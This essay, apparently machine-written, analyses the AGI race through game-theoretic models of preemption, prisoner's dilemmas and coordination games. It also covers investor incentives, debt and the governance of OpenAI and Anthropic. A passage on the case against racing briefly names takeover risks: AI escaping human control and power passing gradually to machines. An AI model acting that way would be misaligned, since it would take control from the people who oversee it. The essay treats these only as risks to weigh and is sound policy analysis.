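The number of firms that creates the most pressure to be reckless depends on how much they have to lose. According to Polborn's formula, two firms are under more pressure than three only if they would lose more in a catastrophe than they would gain by winning. This is true of the founder in the running example, who could win 50 or lose 100. Shareholders have nothing further to lose, so by the same formula the pressure on them rises with every additional firm. Companies that follow their shareholders' financial interests would therefore become more reckless as competitors joined, even in Polborn's model.

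### More than one winner and more than one source of danger

Many race models give the whole prize to one firm, and the size of the prize matters greatly. In Gan's main example, three labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and they share the other half equally if there is no catastrophe. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Reducing the prize to a quarter of the industry's value would have almost the same effect.

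An industry in which several developers share the customers might therefore be much safer than a winner-take-all race. The exact figures are less certain because Gan did not measure how much a head start is worth, and instead chose the value that would make three labs spend half of their computing power on research.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing firm might run a dangerous experiment or release an unsafe system shortly after the leader. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk. If the two sides matter equally, each gets only half the benefit of its own caution but still bears the full loss of speed. When the rivals are fully hostile and know nothing about their capabilities, this halves the safety level.

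A trailing firm is not always more dangerous than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between states and finds that when the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### When safety helps a business

Extra safety work doesn't have to slow research. In Gan's main example, labs use 50% of their computing power for research, 5% for safety, and 45% to serve customers. A lab could do several times as much safety work by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue.

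But safer technology can encourage firms to go faster. If every lab has to spend 25% on safety, Gan's labs raise their research to the remaining 75% and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs also speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at the old speed. The model probably exaggerates this response because its labs earn nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by neglecting them.

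Some safety work also improves the product. A company will pay more for an AI agent that follows instructions and protects the company's data, especially if the agent needs less supervision. The Stanford study that Graylin co-wrote found much larger productivity gains where agents worked independently than where people had to approve their work. This suggests that trustworthy agents are worth more to customers, although the companies may have given their agents independence only on easier tasks. Insurers also increasingly refuse to cover AI-related damage, so customers will have to pay for more of it themselves and have another reason to want reliable systems.

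Evidence that customers would pay for a lower risk of catastrophe is much harder to find. Customers can see whether an AI system makes mistakes in their accounts, but they can't easily tell whether the developer's next model has a 5% or a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Most of the benefit of a safer model would also go to people other than the customer. Developers under commercial pressure could therefore make very reliable products and still take too much risk with their most powerful systems.

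Companies may also value a reputation for safety with governments. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to internal safety controls and independent audits. They signed voluntarily, which suggests they saw some benefit or expected the burden to be small. But as Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

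Firms might slow down to protect their own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, these firms can pause and restart.

Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and going no faster than safety research limits that growth to 6%. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better at the safe pace once that risk exceeds 4% a year. A firm that broke away would lead only briefly, because its rival would notice and race to catch up.

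Of the two strategies, racing and keeping to the safe pace, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, both are, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down at lower levels of risk. The model also assumes that firms can't speed up safety research by spending more on it, so they can only wait.

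In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements are consistent with a shared fear of disaster, but critics warned that government intervention could protect the leading companies' profits. A leading company also has a commercial reason to favour a slowdown.

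The model also assumes that each firm can see how advanced its rival is, but AI companies often have private models more capable than their public ones. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a new capability becomes visible, firms find it harder to keep to the safe pace, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

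## When firms race although the expected payoff is negative

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms in a crowded race may take part even when they expect to lose from AGI. Tan reaches a similar result with only two players. Tan looks at the end of the race, when a player has a system ready and must decide whether to deploy it. A player may deploy early to stop its rival from deploying first, which economists call preemption. Tan's players are "sovereign agents", such as the United States and China, but the same calculation can apply to two firms.

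### Tan's preemption model

The first player to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the prize, S the follower's share, π the safety probability, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. The follower avoids that cost, but it can't avoid a catastrophe that the leader causes.

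Suppose S is 0, π is 80%, and D is 100, the same as the founder's loss in the running example. Deployment costs 10 on top of what the players have already spent on development. The leader then expects a payoff of 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the follower expects −20. These numbers and the later variations on them are illustrative.

A player that is sure its rival will deploy can only lead or follow. Both payoffs include the same −20, so the danger of catastrophe does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading is better if 0.8V is more than 10, which means a prize V above 12.5. In general, this preemption threshold is I/[(1 − 2S)π], which does not include D.

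A player without a rival would need a prize of 37.5 for deploying to break even with never deploying, which is worth 0. The two players together gain only if the prize is above 62.5, because a catastrophe costs each of them 100.

When the prize is between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the prize is 25, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a player that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 10 than 20.

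| Loss in a catastrophe, D (illustrative) | Leading beats following above | Deployment breaks even at | The two players jointly gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The width of the loss-making range is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, so it grows from 25 to 50 when D doubles from 100 to 200. Tan subtracts them in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but correctly concludes that the range widens. The players deploy above 12.5 in every row, so a larger D doesn't make them more willing to deploy, but it does increase their expected loss when they do.

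Tan contrasts the AGI race, in which waiting offers no protection, with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy fears retaliation, so waiting is worth about 0. With the same numbers, an attacker would need a prize of 37.5 to justify striking first, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on this research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If three years of research bring π to 80%, another three years bring it to 96%. With a prize of 25, the leader would then expect +10 instead of −10, and the follower −4 instead of −20. The delay would turn a joint loss of 30 into a joint gain of 6, but neither player has reason to wait if it expects the other to deploy now.

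### How certain the rival's move must be

Tan's result depends on the premise that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan argues that the race is already under way, so each player treats its opponent's acceleration as the default. The following extension, which is not in Tan's paper, tests how much the result depends on that premise.

Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. Assume that S is 0 and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, because the player faces a catastrophe only if the rival goes ahead. Deploying is still worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player should therefore deploy if the prize is above

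[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

The formula gives the ordinary break-even point of 37.5 if q is 0 and Tan's threshold of 12.5 if q is 1, where D drops out. For values of q in between, the threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. With a prize of 25, deploying is worth −10 and waiting is worth −20q, so waiting is better if q is less than one half.

| Chance that the rival deploys, q (illustrative) | Prize needed if D is 100 | Prize needed if D is 1,000 |
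|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 75% | 18.75 | 75 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

With a D of 1,000 and a prize of 25, the player should wait unless q is above 95%. A very large disaster can therefore deter a player that slightly doubts its rival will go ahead. Tan's conclusion that the size of the disaster makes no difference holds only when the player is certain that its rival will go ahead.

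There is still a good argument that q could be high. Suppose both players expect the prize to grow past 37.5 next year, when each would deploy even if the other held back. A player that foresees this would rather deploy just before its rival, for an expected loss close to 0, than follow and lose 20. But the rival can foresee that too and deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, back to when the prize is only 12.5 and the leader and the follower both expect to lose 20.

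This reasoning is fragile when the prize is just above 12.5. Going first is then barely better than following, whereas holding back would save almost 20 if the rival also held back. A small doubt about what the rival will do is therefore enough to make waiting the better choice.

Having more rivals raises q, the chance that at least one will deploy. If each rival has an independent 30% chance of deploying, q is 30% with one rival, 51% with two and 83% with five. With a prize of 25 and a D of 100, a player should wait if it has one such rival and deploy if it has two.

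Inspections could raise or lower q. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from deployment, the leading player would return to the ordinary break-even rule. But if monitoring showed that a rival was nearly ready, a player that was behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, would slow the race. Players might raise their estimates of D, but D has no effect on the preemption threshold. But a disaster could also change their other estimates. If they lowered π from 80% to 60%, the threshold in Tan's formula would rise from 12.5 to 16.7. If each also came to see a 20% chance that the other would hold back, it would rise to 30. Tan accepts that a disaster could make a difference if it led governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

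### Believing oneself safer than the rival

A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D times the difference between the two safety probabilities.

Suppose a firm thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance. If the prize for success is zero, the firm expects a payoff of −30 from deploying, with −20 from the danger and −10 from the cost. It expects −40 if the rival deploys instead, so it still prefers to deploy.

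This motive grows stronger the more a developer fears catastrophe. If D is 1,000, the saviour premium rises from 20 to 200, so the developers who worry most about AGI could be the most eager to build it first. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Amodei, for example, has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

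The reasoning is sound if the firm really is safer and its rival is certain to deploy, because going first would cut the risk from 40% to 20%. But two rivals can't each be safer than the other. If both firms have a 60% chance of being safe and each believes its own chance is 80%, each expects a payoff of −30 from deploying with no prize, when the correct figure is −50.

Even a firm that is right about its own safety needs to be fairly sure what its rival will do. With no prize, deploying is worth −30 and waiting is worth −40q, where q is the probability that the rival deploys, so the firm should deploy only if q is above 75%. With a prize of 25, it should deploy if q is above 25%.

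Honest mistakes also add to the danger when several developers can act alone. The developer most optimistic about its own system will tend to deploy first, and is more likely than the others to have underestimated the risk. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg introduced in 2016.

### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination game and preemption

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game of the kind also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player does better by matching the other's choice. Both racing and both holding back are then equilibria, and a race can start simply because each side expects the other to start one.

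*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, shows how one game can turn into the other. In its model, two countries each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

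The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it pays the shared cost.

If A is 50, B is 10 and x is 30%, the left side is 0.2 × 40, or 8. The next table shows one player's payoff at shared costs of 5 and 20, and in Tan's model with a prize of 25. In Tan's model, "racing" means trying to deploy first, and if both players try, each has an even chance of leading.

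| One player's payoff (illustrative) | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 5) | Coordination game (c = 20) | Preemption (V = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only this player races | 33 | 18 | −10 |
| Only the rival races | 17 | 2 | −20 |
| Both race | 25 | 10 | −15 |

With a shared cost of 5, racing alone raises a country's payoff from 30 to 33. With a shared cost of 20, it lowers the payoff from 30 to 18, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival races, the country bears the shared cost whether or not it races too. The cost then cancels out of the comparison, as D does in Tan's model, and racing is better whether the cost is 5 or 20.

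Tan says that the two models differ because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan studies a race in progress. In Tan's analysis, a player never expects the outcome in which both hold back. Once that outcome is a real possibility, the last column has the same structure as the coordination game. Tan's three thresholds then separate four different situations:

| Prize when D is 100 (illustrative) | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Situation |
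|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Hold back | Hold back | No race |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 62.5 | Race | Race | Both expect to gain from racing |

The entire "suicide region" is therefore a coordination game. The prize of 50 in the running example is in the next range up, where the founder would deploy even if the rival held back.

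Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls the two motives for racing "greed", which is what a player gains by breaking away from a cooperative rival, and "fear", which is what it saves by matching an uncooperative one. With a prize of 25, only fear leads a player to race, so credible reassurance could be enough to stop both players. With a prize of 50, greed adds 10 to the incentive to race, so the players would also need a penalty or some other change in their payoffs.

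Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the shared cost if either accelerates, even if the one that holds back wins. Under this assumption, a careful country does nothing for safety by winning. If the cost instead arises only when the winner has accelerated, a careful country might prevent the danger by winning. With the same numbers, holding back then becomes the best choice whatever the rival does once c is above about 27. This variation is not in their report, but it shows that cooperation may be easier than their main model implies if careful development still has a reasonable chance of winning.

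### Repeated choices and sabotage

Countries can also change their speed as research proceeds. Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress, so they may continue steady development even if the final round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

With a shared cost of 5, a country that accelerates alone has a net gain of 3 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, steady development is an equilibrium as long as it earns a country at least a third of a unit more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, steady development must earn at least 3 units more per round. Cooperation is therefore harder to maintain when AGI is likely to arrive soon.

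Two countries might also agree to develop AGI steadily, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. This threat can work if AGI is probably far off, because a country that breaks the agreement would lose the benefits of cooperation for a long time. But each country must be able to see what the other is doing, and steady development must leave them better off in the meantime than a race would. AI companies could find the second condition hard to meet, because faster progress often brings in customers.

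Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Repeating the game increases the instability, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

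It is unclear whether countries could carry out sabotage on the necessary scale. One deterrence proposal relies on states threatening to disable any rival's attempt to dominate AI, but a RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat "just isn't credible". If so, countries may have less power to stop each other than either the proposal or Root's equilibrium requires.

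### Whether the race is really a prisoner's dilemma

People who think an AGI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", which would make any arms control agreement unstable. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because, unlike with nuclear weapons, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, and a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

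The philosophy teacher replies that the necessary chance depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose nothing happens if neither side builds, and a side that builds alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the other side holds back, it's better to hold back too when

chance of catastrophe > 1 / (1 + R)

where R is the number of times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. Ash's 50% is correct if R is 1. If R is 9, the necessary chance is 10%, and if R is 99, it is 1%. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the race would be a coordination game as long as they thought a catastrophe was at least nine times as bad as winning was good.

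The founder in the running example could win 50 or lose 100, so R is only 2 and the necessary chance of catastrophe is 33%. A system that is ready to deploy has only a 20% chance of causing one, so the founder is in a prisoner's dilemma. The founder would need to care about more than a personal loss to be in the coordination game.

The formula does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. But a worse defeat means that each side needs more trust in the other. In Tan's example with a prize of 25, suppose the follower would also lose 12.5 if the leader's AGI worked. The follower would then expect −30 instead of −20, and a player should deploy once q was above one third instead of one half. Aschenbrenner and Ash therefore have a point about how easily cooperation could break down, even if they are wrong about the type of game.

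One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the value of winning might be as large as the loss from catastrophe, since a winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. Leaders might also want AGI quickly because they hope it would save them from dying of old age. Either consideration would lower R and make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. But the essay's model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI could also cause one, holding back might be the best choice whatever the rival did.

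### The cases for and against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters assume that AGI could be built soon and that it would give whoever controlled it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gains this advantage, and that another country is already racing or soon will be.

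Supporters add that faster development would bring cures and economic growth sooner. They also expect it to help safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and could use them as assistants. And if AI started to improve itself rapidly, a country slightly behind might never catch up.

The argument about safety research is a reason to doubt Tan's assumption that waiting makes AGI safer. If researchers had no better systems to study during a three-year delay, π might hardly rise. But the objection is weaker at deployment, because the advanced system already exists by then and researchers can study it before release.

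Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that supporters of racing rely too much on technical research. Making AI do what its designers intend would address the danger that it escapes human control, but would not by itself prevent deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each of these five dangers had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%. Eliminating the danger of AI escaping control would reduce it only to about 19%.

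They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities achieve little if the developer won't stop when a system fails them. Legislation and international negotiations also take time, and racing encourages secrecy that makes public oversight difficult.

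Winning might also be worth less than supporters expect. A rival only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself by stealing the leader's model, learning from its outputs or sabotaging its data centres. A country that lost control of its own AGI would gain no strategic advantage from having built it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent these arguments by changing the payoffs one step at a time. Only the order of the numbers matters, and each row gives the payoffs to one country:

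| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though a race now hurts both sides more. In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Only the fourth is clearly a coordination game. The argument therefore depends heavily on doubts about the value of winning and on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety and a lower risk of war.

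Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may overstate the case for racing. In the second row they reduce the payoff when both countries race but leave the payoff for racing alone at 4. A country racing alone would face less pressure to cut corners, but it could still lose control of its AGI or provoke an attack. If the added danger also lowered that payoff to 3, the case for racing against a cautious rival would disappear one step earlier.

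In every row, racing remains the better reply to a rival that races, since its payoff is 1 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country's decision to race could persuade its rival to do the same. In Tan's model, this would mean that a player's conduct before deployment could change q.

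They also argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in an AGI race, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries and laboratories. This is reasonable evidence that governments were not racing, but companies were already competing hard.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, rivals who want to survive have a strong reason to stop the country from building it, by force if necessary, so a stronger argument for winning also implies a more dangerous race. They also warn of losing control of AI and of damage to liberal democracy, and conclude that countries face a trust dilemma in which cooperation is achievable.

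Cooperation would still depend on whether countries could check each other's conduct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend verification, combined with penalties large enough to deter cheating. They are less sure about threats of sabotage, which might give safety research more time but could lead to a military attack if a country mistakenly believed a rival was training a forbidden system.

### What changes when the players are firms

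Most of these models describe countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, so they leave out the companies' tactics. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma applies its argument to companies as well as countries, but companies differ in ways that affect the result.

The most important difference is who bears the loss. For a shareholder with limited liability, D is 0, which makes all three of Tan's thresholds 12.5. With a prize of 25, the leader's shareholders expect +10 and the follower's expect 0, so there is no "suicide region" for them. A firm that considered only its shareholders' money would deploy at the same prize as a frightened founder facing a rival certain to deploy, and would consider the decision profitable. Without a rival, the firm would still deploy, whereas the founder would stop.

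Two firms' joint payoff leaves out almost everyone, whereas countries' joint payoff can at least include their own citizens' gains and losses. In the running example, deploying the finished system is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 − 10, or −1,210, to society as a whole, even if both firms expect to profit.

Losing a commercial race is also usually less serious than foreign domination. The losing firm's employees can find other jobs, and its investors may own shares in the winner. Such a stake has the same effect as a larger share for the follower. If S were 10%, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 15.6.

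An existing business can make a firm more afraid of falling behind, though it could also give the firm more to gain from a joint delay. Suppose each firm has a business worth 10, which it would lose if its rival's AGI succeeded or if either firm caused a catastrophe. With a D of 100, leading would beat following for any prize above 2.5, because it would also give the firm a chance to save its business. But deploying would be better than both firms holding back only if the prize were above 40.

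Unlike countries, firms also have a government above them that can inspect their systems, require safety tests and punish violations. This could lower each firm's estimate of q and help it wait. But a government has little control over foreign developers, and if it believes it is in a race with another country, it may be unwilling to slow its own firms down.

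## What investors own and in which outcomes it pays

An investor can back an AGI attempt by buying shares or by lending the developer money. OpenAI's early investors instead accepted a capped-profit interest, which pays like a share up to a fixed multiple of the investment. Large technology companies often invest as strategic partners, owning part of a developer while also doing business with it.

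The next table compares these claims for someone who invests 1 in the running example. Shareholders together put in 10 for a prize of 50, so an investment of 1 buys a claim to 5. The cap is three times the investment. The loan pays for chips that the lender can sell for 0.8 after a failure. The partner buys the same share as an ordinary investor, but also earns 0.5 by selling the developer computing power during the attempt and another 0.5 if the attempt succeeds.

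| Claim bought for 1 (illustrative) | Failure | Success | Catastrophe | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Capped-profit interest | 0 | 3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Loan for chips | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic partner's stake | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | +1.7 |

The lender has to charge 50% interest to break even, because the developer repays in full only 40% of the time. A developer with a profitable existing business could borrow at a lower interest rate, since it could repay the loan without reaching AGI.

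The lender gets nothing if a catastrophe leaves nobody able to use the chips, but it might still recover 0.8 after a survivable disaster that leaves the data centres intact. The partner keeps the 0.5 it earned before the disaster, which is worth something only if the partner survives.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, so it can pay like a loan if the company fails and like a share if it succeeds. Anthropic has raised money with convertible notes. Mowshowitz attributes the company's accounting loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to the rising value of these notes, and considers them already converted in practice.

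### How debt encourages risk

Debt can make shareholders prefer a gamble to a safer project that is worth more. Suppose the firm in the example could spend its 10 on ordinary AI products and bring in 25 for certain. The AGI attempt has a 40% chance of bringing in 50, or 20 on average, so a firm without debt would choose the products. In a firm with debt, shareholders keep only what remains after the lenders are repaid, and limited liability means they don't have to cover any shortfall.

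| Debt (illustrative) | Shareholders' payoff from products | Shareholders' expected payoff from AGI | Lenders' expected payoff from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| 15 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 | 8 |

Shareholders prefer the AGI attempt once the debt is above about 8.3. With a debt of 15, shareholders gain 4 from choosing it and lenders lose 9.

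A lender who puts up 10 and expects the firm to gamble will demand 25 in return, because it will be repaid only 40% of the time. But a firm that owes 25 would have nothing left after selling its ordinary products, so the larger debt makes the gamble even more attractive. The shareholders would then receive 10 on average. They would do better to make an enforceable promise to build only the products, because they would then owe just 10 and keep 15. For this reason, loan agreements often restrict what a borrower may do, although a loan meant to pay for an AGI attempt can hardly forbid one.

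Long contracts for computing power can have a similar effect, because the developer has to pay its suppliers before its shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and threaten its access to computing power. A company close to default might gamble on launching a system early. Anthropic's shareholders currently have too much to lose for this to be very tempting, since the offering price in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The temptation would grow if the share price collapsed while the commitments remained. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders, because they could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy.

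### OpenAI's change from capped profits to shares

When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In the running example, a cap of 100 would matter only if the prize exceeded 1,000, the total value of AGI to everyone, so OpenAI's cap was relevant only to an extraordinary success.

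OpenAI also advised its investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%. According to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026), the nonprofit holds 26% and can appoint the whole board. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

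By a rough comparison, the change left the nonprofit better off if the prize is small and worse off if it is large. Suppose investors had put in 10 and their returns were capped at 100 times that, or 1,000. The nonprofit would have received nothing from a prize of 50 under the cap, but its 26% stake gives it 13. If the prize were 5,000, it would have received 4,000 under the cap and gets only 1,300 with the stake. The two arrangements give it the same amount at a prize of about 1,350. This leaves out the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which would narrow the gap after a very large success.

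Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The April 2026 revision removed that condition, so achieving AGI would no longer by itself end these payments.

OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on the listing.

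### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sells only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports. Anthropic describes them in its October 2026 prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
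| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Strategic partners share in the profits but have almost no say over how Anthropic earns them. Their shares generally gain voting rights when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Public investors can vote, but the founders' single share carries more votes than all of theirs combined.

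Together, the trust and the founders can choose the entire board. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but doubts that it is one for AI safety.

Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-member board on which the trust chose four directors, common shareholders chose two, and investors with preferred shares chose one. One of the trust's seats was empty, so its three directors could tie with the other three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would then have the deciding vote. The company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust.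 Any such power would have to be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic's board is free to put safety ahead of profit, which could make the shares less valuable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because the company has a duty to serve humanity as well as shareholders.

Investors without control can still pressure the company, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares. Mills points out that investors may want Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, which could conflict with its safety commitments.

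### From a successful AGI to a payout

Shareholders benefit from successful AGI only if the developer captures some of the value, the law still protects ownership, the state leaves owners most of the profit, the people in control pay it out, and money can still buy things the owners want. The following probabilities are illustrative, and each assumes that all the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition (illustrative) | Chance that it holds | Chance that all hold so far | Shareholder's expected payoff |
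|---|---|---|---|
| The developer captures the prize of 50 | 80% | 80% | +6.0 |
| The law protects ownership | 90% | 72% | +4.4 |
| The state does not take most of the profit | 80% | 57.6% | +1.5 |
| Those in control pay it out | 90% | 51.8% | +0.4 |
| Money still buys what people want | 90% | 46.7% | −0.7 |

Although each condition is likely to hold, the shareholder's expected gain of 10 turns into a small loss. To break even, the shareholder needs at least a 50% chance that all five conditions hold together, which means an average probability of about 87% for each.

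This effect is easy to exaggerate by counting the same danger more than once. A coup, for example, could end the rule of law, lead to a seizure of profits and put someone new in charge of the company. If one such upheaval caused all the failures to pay, and it happened in 20% of successes, the shareholder would be paid in the other 80% and the expected payoff would be +6.

The table also treats each condition as all or nothing. In practice, the state might take only part of the prize. If it were certain to take half, the shareholder's expected payoff would be 0. A very large prize can also make up for an uncertain payout. With the table's probabilities, a prize of 100 would give the shareholder an expected payoff of +8.7.

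The most familiar danger is that competition could eliminate the profits from the start. The other conditions for a payoff involve the law, politics and how companies are run.

### Whether owners would keep their rights

A share is a legal claim, so its value depends on courts enforcing it. A developer whose AGI gave it great military or political power might be able to ignore court rulings. Electricity and computers changed the economy without abolishing shareholders, but they could not do the work of soldiers and judges, as AGI might.

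An AGI developer would have some reasons not to cheat its shareholders. The people running it would probably own shares themselves, and they would depend on suppliers and customers who expect the developer to honour its contracts. A developer that cheated its shareholders would normally find it hard to raise money again, although one with a working AGI might not need to.

The state is a more immediate concern, because it can already seize a company legally. Porcaro explains that the American constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property but puts few limits on what it can take. If a company had 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and gain control.

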